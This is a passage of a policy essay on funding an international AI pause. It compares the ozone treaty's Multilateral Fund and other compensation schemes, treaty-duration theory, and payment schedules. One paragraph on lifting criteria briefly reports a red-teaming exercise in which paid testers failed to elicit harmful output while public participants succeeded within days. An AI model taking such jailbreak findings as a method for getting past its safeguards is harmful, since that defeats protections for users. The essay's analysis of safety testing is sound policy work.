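The funders' main objection was that TEAP measured cuts from a country's baseline rather than from its actual use. A developing country's limit on HFCs depends on a baseline that includes an allowance for the HCFCs it is giving up. If a country's baseline is 100 tonnes and it uses 80, it already meets a limit of 90, but TEAP's method would still count the cost of cutting ten tonnes. TEAP replied that it was following the members' instructions. Basing the low estimate on the latest consumption figures would have reduced the funding requirement, but several delegations opposed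 this.

Two of the funders, Australia and the United States, said that the Fund's 2024–2026 budget had far exceeded developing countries' needs, and spending in that round supports their claim. The Fund had $965 million and is carrying $335 million into the next round, which implies that it needed only about $630 million. The $695 million for 2027–2029 would be enough to repeat the work of 2024–2026.

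However, the next three years require more work. By 2030, developing countries must cut HCFCs to 2.5% of their baseline, from the 32.5% allowed since 2025, while most of them make their first cuts in HFCs. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the agreed sum did not reflect real and growing needs. The Fund will be $535 million short even if the bottom of TEAP's revised range is right. Some of that cost could move into the 2030–2032 round, but the treaty's deadlines would stay the same.

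### Long plans and short budgets

A country's phase-out plan can last much longer than one budget period. The executive committee approves the plan's total cost in principle, along with targets and a schedule of instalments. It releases each instalment at a later meeting, after the country reports its progress and shows that it is meeting the targets. The country can plan years ahead, but it has no guarantee like an American landowner's, because later instalments depend on budgets that funders have not yet agreed.

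Each new needs estimate includes instalments already promised under approved plans as well as the likely cost of new plans. HCFC plans hold back 10% of the money for the refrigeration servicing sector until the final year, to give countries a reason to finish. TEAP expects those last payments to fall due in 2030, after the new budget ends, so it assigned $59 million to $73 million of the cost of phasing out HCFC use to the following round.

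The Fund also pays for each reduction only once. A country with an approved plan to phase out HCFCs completely cannot claim more money for the same chemicals. Changing the plan later might change the country's targets but not its funding. The Fund therefore limits what it owes under each plan, although its total bill for all countries and chemicals is not fixed.

Unspent money gives the fund some protection against a disappointing budget. At the spending rate implied for 2024–2026, about $210 million a year, the $335 million carried over would last about 19 months. KEDO had no comparable reserve when contributions for North Korea's oil ran short.

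The members also asked TEAP for indicative figures for later rounds, to support "a stable and sufficient level of funding". The latest figures, which are not binding, are $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030–2032 and $600 million to $700 million for 2033–2035. At the Kigali meeting, Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, asked for an "adequate and predictable" budget for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica.

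### New chemicals, new costs

The members have repeatedly given the Fund more to pay for. Developing countries had to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. The members added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) to the treaty in 1992, and developing countries have until 2040 to end the last uses. In 2016, the members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs).

HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Industry adopted them to replace HCFCs, so the earlier phase-out caused part of the new bill. Most developing countries must cut HFCs by 10% by 2029, 30% by 2035 and 80% by 2045. India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states have a later schedule that ends with an 85% cut in 2047.

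These dates extended the Fund's work by decades. TEAP's estimate of $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion for HFCs in 2027–2035 is more than half of everything the Fund approved in its first 35 years, and about four times the estimated cost of finishing the HCFC phase-out. Most countries would still have most of their HFC cuts to make after 2035. The executive committee plans to review its cost rules for HFCs in 2028.

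The members could agree to the amendment without creating another fund or first estimating the whole cost. A decision adopted alongside it promised that developed countries would provide enough additional money to offset the cost of the new obligations, but gave no amount. The members then set the amount one three-year budget at a time. They raised the 2024–2026 budget to $965 million, partly because the HCFC and HFC programmes were starting to overlap. But ten years after the promise, they agreed on the smallest new contributions since the Fund's first round.

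The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the Fund has approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million, an average of only $1.9 million each. Later stages will require larger cuts in HFCs.

The number of recipients is also uncertain, because the amendment applies only to countries that ratify it. In April 2026, 19 of the 144 eligible developing countries had not ratified it. TEAP assumed that all of them would do so by 2029. When Japan questioned this assumption, TEAP acknowledged that it was optimistic.

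### Late money and underfunding

Money pledged to the Fund may not be immediately available as cash because promissory notes delay payment. TEAP's definition of carried-over money also includes contributions that the Fund expects from the previous round. The $246 million held back from 2018–2020 equalled 46% of that round's budget. The members described it as "remaining funds that were due", which does not separate late contributions from money that the Fund had received but not spent, so the figure cannot show how much funders failed to pay.

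Missed payments are a clearer problem for the separate trust fund that pays for the treaty's secretariat and meetings, even though the treaty is successful and these bills are small and predictable. At the Bangkok meeting, the secretariat warned that this fund could fall below its required reserve by 2031, and some delegates blamed members that had not paid their assessed shares.

When the members of the ozone treaty created the Multilateral Fund, they also gave developing countries a legal defence in case funding fell short. Under Article 5, these countries' ability to comply depends on effective financial help and access to technology. A country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations because this help is inadequate. The members must consider the case at their next meeting, and until then nobody can use the treaty's non-compliance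 procedure against the country.

This clause gives an underfunded recipient time but not money, which is still better protection than North Korea had when its oil arrived late. Developing countries also hold seven seats on the executive committee, so funders cannot rewrite the project approval rules on their own.

Recipients can also resist new obligations. In July 2026, Lesotho proposed that the treaty's experts assess nitrous oxide, another gas that damages the ozone layer, but then withdrew it for further consultation. Bahrain and six other countries argued that members were already devoting significant resources to existing commitments, which new ones could put at risk. They also pointed to the gas's importance in agriculture.

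The protections work less well for small countries. A country that uses very little refrigerant still has to train technicians and control imports, and the cost of doing so does not shrink in proportion to its use. Cuba warned that funding for such countries' first HFC plans was already insufficient and that the shortage would worsen in the second stage.

### Dates, substitutes and small sums

The Fund's record is good. The Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%, and almost all members have met their first HFC targets. Developing countries joined, and funders have paid for more than three decades, even though the total bill was unknown.

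Trade restrictions also gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol and follow its rules. The treaty restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Its members can also restrict trade with a member that breaks the rules, and they did so for the first time in 2025, when they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs. The Fund's success is therefore weak evidence that three-year budgets could hold a coalition together by themselves.

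The fund's needs were also much easier to estimate than those of a conditional halt would be. The treaty sets the dates by which countries must cut each chemical, and governments report how much they use. TEAP can therefore multiply the required reduction by a cost per kilogram, though the top of the range it estimated in May was still 37% above the bottom. A conditional halt has no timetable, and its costs are forgone benefits, which nobody can observe.

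Spending on each chemical could end once factories had adopted a substitute. A factory that has switched to another refrigerant does not need to be paid every year to keep using it. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute, so a state's losses could continue or grow until the halt ended.

The ozone fund's sums were also small. At the illustrative $10 billion a year, one three-year budget for an AI fund would be $30 billion, more than five times the new contributions agreed for the Multilateral Fund in all its rounds since 1991 combined.

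## Payment schedules for an AI pause compared

The ozone fund, the farmland contracts and furlough all limited how much funders had promised at any one time, but they used different rules. The costs of such rules are easier to compare if every schedule starts from the same illustrative assumptions. Take a payment of $10 billion a year, a discount rate of 3%, and a halt that is equally likely to be short (an ending rate of 0.5, or two years on average) or long (0.05, or 20 years). Four schedules are worth comparing:

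- flat payments until the halt ends
- a sunset clause that stops flat payments after five years
- payments that fall by 20% a year from the start
- reviewed payments, which stay at $10 billion a year for five years and then continue until year 15 at a rate between $4 billion and $10 billion, which funders set at reviews after years 5 and 10.

Under every schedule, payments stop if the halt ends before the schedule does. Funders would owe the guaranteed minimum of $4 billion even if a review ended without agreement.

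| Schedule | Expected bill, short halt | Expected bill, long halt | Average of the two | Bill if the halt never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10/0.53 = $18.9bn | 10/0.08 = $125bn | $72bn | 10/0.03 = $333bn |
| Five-year sunset | 18.9 × (1 − e^(−2.65)) = $17.5bn | 125 × (1 − e^(−0.4)) = $41.2bn | $29bn | 333 × (1 − e^(−0.15)) = $46bn |
| Falling 20% a year | 10/0.73 = $13.7bn | 10/0.28 = $35.7bn | $25bn | 10/0.23 = $43bn |
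| Reviewed, minimum rate after year 5 | 17.5 + 0.5 = $18bn | 41.2 + 18.5 = $59.7bn | $39bn | 46 + 30 = $76bn |
| Reviewed, full rate to year 15 | 18.9 × (1 − e^(−7.95)) = $18.9bn | 125 × (1 − e^(−1.2)) = $87.4bn | $53bn | 333 × (1 − e^(−0.45)) = $121bn |

The factors in brackets remove the payments that would have been due after the cut-off. For example, the exponent for the sunset clause and a short halt is the sum of the discount and ending rates (0.53) multiplied by five years.

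The sunset clause and the declining schedule cost funders similar amounts but spread the payments over time very differently. Under the sunset clause, a recipient gets the full $10 billion a year until the fifth anniversary and then nothing. Under the declining schedule, payments fall to $3.7 billion a year by the fifth anniversary and $1.4 billion a year by the tenth, but never stop completely.

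The halt has a 43% chance of outlasting the sunset clause. If it does, it will probably be a long one, lasting another 18 years on average. If a recipient's loss stays at $10 billion a year, the sunset clause covers 93% of the expected loss from a short halt but only 33% of the expected loss from a long one. The guaranteed minimum raises coverage for a long halt to 48%. Even reviewed payments stop by year 15, and the halt has a 24% chance of continuing after that.

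The sunset clause keeps costs low only if funders let the payments lapse. If they renewed them once for another five years, the expected bill would rise from $29 billion to $44 billion, and a second renewal would bring it to $53 billion. Britain extended furlough six times, so a treasury should not assume that an end date will hold.

Funders who disagree about how long the halt will last would also find declining payments easier to accept than flat ones, because their cost estimates would be closer. A funder that put the chance of a short halt at 50% would expect flat payments to cost $72 billion and declining payments to cost $25 billion. A funder that put the chance at 80% would expect them to cost $40 billion and $18 billion. Their estimates would differ by $32 billion for flat payments but only $7 billion for declining ones.

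### Why states sign for short terms

Research on treaties offers some support for limiting the length of a commitment. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, asks how states can make credible agreements when they don't know how the gains will be divided. In the basic model, two states choose between one long agreement and a short one that they renegotiate. During the short agreement, they observe its effects and revise their beliefs. Renegotiating has drawbacks, but so does breaking a promise, and cautious states will accept some loss for the chance to correct a bad bargain. That chance is worth more when the gains are more uncertain. Once the states have learned enough, they can make the agreement permanent.

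The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term and was later made permanent. During the negotiations, Italy's delegate warned that a permanent commitment would put future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every state that did not withdraw. The negotiators settled on an initial term of 25 years, with regular review conferences. Some early fears, such as the worry that the treaty would obstruct European integration, proved groundless, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

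*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested the theory statistically on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that states used finite terms more often when they faced greater uncertainty. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes a sample of 234 agreements, most of them finite, and argues that a series of short agreements can support cooperation for decades. For example, coffee-exporting countries agreed on quotas in 1962 and renegotiated them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%, and African growers with rising production would probably not have accepted the original shares permanently.

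Short terms also make an agreement quicker to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that states took about twice as long to negotiate agreements without an end date as agreements with one. It attributes the difference to states bargaining harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Governments that want to start an AI pause quickly might therefore find it easier to agree on payments for five years than for as long as the pause lasts.

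This evidence shows which terms states choose, but it is weaker evidence that those terms make states keep their promises, because states that already expect to go on cooperating may be the ones that sign a series of short deals. *Design in Context* (2014) adds that theories of treaty design have overlooked existing agreements between the partners, which could affect the terms of a new one.

The states in Koremenos's model are uncertain about how an agreement divides the gains, and they gradually find out. Short terms are less useful when other events obscure the agreement's effects. The losses from an AI halt, by contrast, would be especially hard to observe, so funders and recipients might have learned little about them after five years.

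Learning more could even break up the agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models a deal that either side can leave at any moment. The deal favours one side, but neither knows which until payoffs arrive. In an earlier version of the model, such deals could end too early or last too long, and vague terms prolonged them by slowing learning. A yearly audit of every state's losses from a halt would make payments fairer, but some states would also learn from it that they had made a bad bargain.

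A lapsed coffee agreement could be replaced a year later with little permanent damage, but if an AI halt lapsed, a developer might train the system that the halt was meant to prevent. The argument for short terms therefore applies better to the payments than to the halt. A treaty could make the halt open-ended and the payments renewable, but recipients would then be bound indefinitely while their funding was promised only for a fixed term, and they might ask for the right to leave if it stopped.

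### How the length of a deal affects investment

Short terms have a drawback that Koremenos's model leaves out, because states may behave differently when they know a new negotiation is coming. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, explains this using climate agreements. A country that has invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners will ask it to cut more in the next round. Countries expect this and invest too little beforehand, which economists call a hold-up problem. In some versions of Harstad's model, frequent short agreements leave everyone worse off than no agreement.

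The equivalent investment under an AI halt would be adaptation. Suppose a recipient could spend $6 billion moving engineers and data centres into other work, and reduce its yearly loss from $10 billion to $7 billion. If its payment stays at $10 billion, it keeps the $3 billion difference each year until the next review. At a 3% discount rate, it needs just over two years of these savings to recover the cost. If funders reset payments to match losses every five years, it would gain nothing by making this investment in the last two years of a term. It would do better to wait until after the review, so that its new payment is set to match the higher loss.

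Longer terms make this happen less often, but they also lock the parties into payments based on old information. Harstad finds that the best length for a climate agreement is longer when the hold-up problem is worse and shorter when the future is more uncertain. An AI halt could easily involve both, so the theory does not give a specific term length.

Harstad also suggests that old commitments should stay in force while the parties negotiate new ones. The default terms can be strict, so that countries prepare for them, and the parties can then agree on easier ones. The guaranteed minimum works similarly. If talks failed, a recipient that had not adapted would still receive $4 billion a year but would find that painful, which gives it a reason to adapt.

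The length of a deal may also affect who joins. In the standard climate model, at most three countries cooperate, because each does better by letting the others pay. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, show how a larger group could form when countries can agree on emissions but not on investments:

1. If every expected member joins, the group signs a long agreement and avoids the hold-up problem.
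2. If one country stays out, the others sign a short agreement, hoping that it will join the next time.
3. Before that next negotiation, the members invest too little in clean energy, so their emissions are higher and the absent country suffers too.
4. Staying out is therefore less attractive, and more countries join at the start.

Harstad gives the largest group that countries would still want to join as 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ). Here δ is the weight that countries put on the next period, and χ is the cost of clean technology relative to the cost of using less energy. With five-year periods and a 3% discount rate, δ is 0.86. If χ is 1, up to 15 countries cooperate, but if χ is 2, only four do. (A separate condition, that the remaining members would really choose a short agreement, holds for both groups.)

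This result is fragile. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements: Investment Lags Matter*, Eichner and Kollenbach add a technology that countries can build within a single period, like many solar and wind farms. If it is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters and the group shrinks to two or three countries. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) instead find that loose, short-lived agreements with many members can do better than demanding, long-lived ones with few.

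There is little evidence from real climate agreements to settle the matter, since Harstad counts only two global ones, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The models also leave out most of what a compensation fund would do, because they treat countries as identical and ignore payments between them. Harstad's survey mentions research on such payments. One study found that they can be necessary for a large group to form when countries are very different, while another found that they can do harm and increase emissions.

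For an AI pause, whether the United States and China take part matters more than the number of participants. If either stayed out, a short agreement among the rest would be a weak threat, because the absent country could use the time to extend its lead. The hold-up problem applies to AI more directly than the theory of participation does.

### What each side stands to lose

How strongly funders and recipients are committed depends partly on the payments still to come. A funder that stops paying saves that money, and a recipient that leaves the halt forfeits it. The table gives the expected value of the remaining payments if the halt is still in force, in the money of the date shown:

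| Schedule | At signing | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $72bn | $110bn | $122bn |
| Five-year sunset | $29bn | $9bn | Nothing |
| Falling 20% a year | $25bn | $15bn | $7bn |
| Reviewed, minimum rate after year 5 | $39bn | $32bn | $21bn |

Flat payments give recipients the most to lose by leaving, but they also give funders the most to save by defaulting, and both amounts grow as the halt continues. Under the sunset clause, a funder would save almost nothing by defaulting after four years, but a recipient that restarts its laboratories at that point would give up only about one more year of payments. The guaranteed minimum falls between the two.

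Unknown duration clearly weakens a funder's commitment to flat payments, because the funder learns over time that it has promised more than it expected. It is less clear that this causes funders to default. North Korea's oil arrived late because legislatures voted too little money each year, a shortfall that could also have happened under a fixed term. Canada ended its payments to fishers early although it had promised them for only five years. The ozone fund's contributors have kept paying without knowing the final total, but they recently agreed to much less than the treaty's experts said was needed. Short budget periods may keep funders in an agreement partly by letting them pay less.

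Uncertainty about how long a halt will last also encourages recipients to stay ready to restart, even if they intend to comply. North Korea carried out maintenance at its frozen plutonium plant, and Canadian fishers kept their licences while they waited for the cod. An AI company could similarly keep its research team together and its data centres powered. This costs more the longer a halt lasts, so a state would probably give up some of that capacity if it knew the halt would take 20 years, but would keep all of it if it thought the halt might end within two.

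Recipients can also demand more at renewal, as expanding coffee producers did when they negotiated for larger quotas. An AI recipient could threaten to restart when its contract expires, just as a US landowner can plough again. The threat would be stronger if the halt depended on every member taking part.

States can have reasons besides payments to stay in a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. If both states think losing control of AI would be harmful enough, each does better by pausing, even without compensation. If they expect less harm, both may race, or the leader may pause while the follower tries to overtake it.

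Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of AI has been rising, citing expert statements and opinion polls. If they are right, a fund might need to pay governments less over time. But a long pause without a serious accident could persuade some governments that the danger had been exaggerated, and they would then want more money to stay in the pause.

### Who gains if officials declare AI safe early?

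When payments depend on the criteria for lifting a pause, safety decisions also affect how much money is paid. Suppose a pause has lasted eight years and recipients still lose $10 billion a year. The next table shows how much each side would gain if officials ended the pause one year sooner, ignoring any effect on safety. It includes a case where recipients are paid more than they lose.

| Schedule | Funders save | Recipients gain |
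|---|---|---|
| Flat, $10bn a year | $10bn | Nothing |
| Flat, $12bn a year | $12bn | −$2bn |
| Five-year sunset | Nothing | $10bn |
| Falling 20% a year | $2bn | $8bn |
| Reviewed, minimum rate | $4bn | $6bn |

The two gains add up to $10 billion in every row because compensation only decides which side bears the yearly cost of the halt. The total financial incentive to end the halt early stays the same, so a funder that changes the schedule to reduce its own incentive increases the recipients' incentive by the same amount.

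Only an overpaid recipient gains from delay. In this example it gains $2 billion a year, a sixth of what funders would save by ending the halt, so financial incentives would more often favour declaring AI safe too early than delaying unnecessarily. But the recipient might have more power over when the halt ends, despite its smaller stake. Finke points out that if lifting the halt required a global AI project that included a particular state, that state could keep the halt in force by refusing to join. If it were overpaid, it could do this to prolong its income, much as North Korea could prolong its oil deliveries by obstructing work on the reactors.

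Companies would also try to influence the decision. Finke expects those with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to satisfy the lifting criteria, whether or not their systems are safe. The result could then depend on the choice of test. In one experiment Finke describes, developers paid people to look for inputs that would make an AI system produce harmful output. The testers spent 3,000 hours in total, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A funder eager to stop paying could argue that the first test was enough, while an overpaid recipient could keep asking for another round of the second.

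These incentives are harder to describe when a state both pays into the fund and hosts companies that lose from the halt, as the United States and China might. If such a state received little compensation, it would save its contributions and recover its companies' lost income as soon as the halt ended.

### Separate decisions on safety and payment

No payment schedule removes the pressure to end a pause early, so the people who judge safety should be independent of those who pay or receive the money. A treaty could have one body decide whether the criteria for lifting the pause have been met, and another make payments according to a fixed formula. The safety body would need its own guaranteed budget so that funders could not influence its decisions by threatening cuts.

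The ozone treaty has a partial version of this separation, since its members set the budget but a technical panel estimates the need. But advisers can be overruled, as when Canada's minister reopened the cod fishery after the department had recommended keeping the moratorium. Under the revised version of MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would at first have power over both the halt and its budget.

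Governments may refuse to let an independent safety body decide when their own industries can restart. Finke prefers that the signatories agree on the criteria for lifting the pause, so that the criteria are neither too lax for some nor too strict for others. The signatories could set these criteria at the start and leave the safety body to decide only whether the evidence meets them. They would still have to revise the criteria as AI changed, and each revision would reopen the conflict over money.

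Reviewing payments and the criteria for lifting the pause on different dates would make it harder to trade safety for money. If the parties reviewed payments after years 5 and 10 and the lifting criteria after years 3, 7 and 12, payment terms would already be settled for at least the next two years at each criteria review. A funder could not then offer a higher rate in return for a more lenient test. It would still save money if the pause ended, so it would still have a motive to weaken the criteria.

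Funders could also stagger their own pledges. Suppose three equal groups of funders each made three-year commitments, with one group's expiring each year. If one group failed to renew, the fund would lose only a third of its income, or $3.3 billion a year. Staggering would protect recipients from a deadlock in a single legislature. It would help less if all the funders lost confidence in the halt at the same time, because the money would run out in three yearly steps.

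### Prepaid reserves

Recipients could rely more on a promise if funders had already handed over some of the money. A reserve covering the next two years of full payments would need about $19.4 billion. As long as funders kept refilling it, recipients would have roughly two years' warning if a government decided to stop paying. The ozone fund's unspent money gives its recipients similar protection.

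The reserve might cost funders little. If it earned 3% and they borrowed at 4%, the difference would be about $0.2 billion a year. The larger obstacle is political, since legislators would have to approve almost two years of spending before the halt had produced any results. But approving the money up front would avoid the legal problem of promising funds they had not yet appropriated.

To guarantee the whole minimum schedule, funders would have to deposit $76 billion at the start, almost twice the schedule's expected cost. A smaller reserve of $46 billion could cover five years at the full rate. After that, two years of minimum payments would require $7.8 billion.

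The treaty would have to specify who receives the money left in the reserve if the halt ends early. Returning it to funders would preserve their reason to declare AI safe, and giving it to recipients would strengthen the recipients' reason to do so. The parties could instead commit it to something that benefits both sides about equally, such as monitoring AI after the halt. Funders would then recover nothing from the reserve by ending the halt early, but they would still avoid any payments not yet made. Recipients would still gain from restarting their industries.

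A neutral institution would have to hold the money, but its host government could still freeze the funds during a dispute. If funders stopped refilling the reserve, recipients would still be paid during the two-year warning period, and they could use that time to negotiate but also to prepare a restart.

### Exit payments

A final payment could ease the end of compensation under a sunset clause. Suppose funders owed recipients $20 billion if the halt was still in force after five years. With a 43% chance of this, the payment would add $7.4 billion to the expected bill, bringing it to about $37 billion. The most funders could owe would rise from $46 billion to $64 billion. Canada's final payment to its fishers in 1998 served a similar purpose.

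A large sum due on a known date would give funders a strong reason to end the halt just before that date. Letting the final payment build up gradually would avoid this. If recipients earned $4 billion of it for each year of the halt and received the total whenever the halt or the payments ended, no single day would add $20 billion to what funders owe. But a short halt would then cost more than under the ordinary sunset clause.

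Exit payments could also discourage recipients from leaving. A fund would struggle to reclaim past payments, so withholding part of each one would be more practical, as the ozone fund does in some plans. If an AI fund held back 20% of a $10 billion yearly payment, the withheld money would be worth $10.8 billion after five years, including interest. The recipient would get this money when the halt ended, or if the funders stopped paying, but would lose it by restarting early.

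This would cost funders nothing extra, although recipients would have less to spend on adapting. An independent arbitrator would have to decide whether a recipient had cheated, because a funder could otherwise make false accusations to avoid paying.

Stricter exit terms could discourage states from joining, but easy exit could limit how much they agree to. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* presents a model in which the possibility that a country will leave reduces how much cooperation is worth agreeing to. Funders might offer less to a recipient that could leave freely, and recipients might give up less capacity if they expected the funders to leave.

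The withheld money would deter a restart only if the other payments covered most of a recipient's losses. If a state loses $10 billion a year and receives flat payments of $10 billion a year, it gains nothing by leaving the pause, so the threat of forfeiting $10.8 billion could be enough to keep it in. If a sunset clause had just ended the payments, the same state would expect to lose another $115 billion by staying, more than ten times what it would forfeit by leaving.
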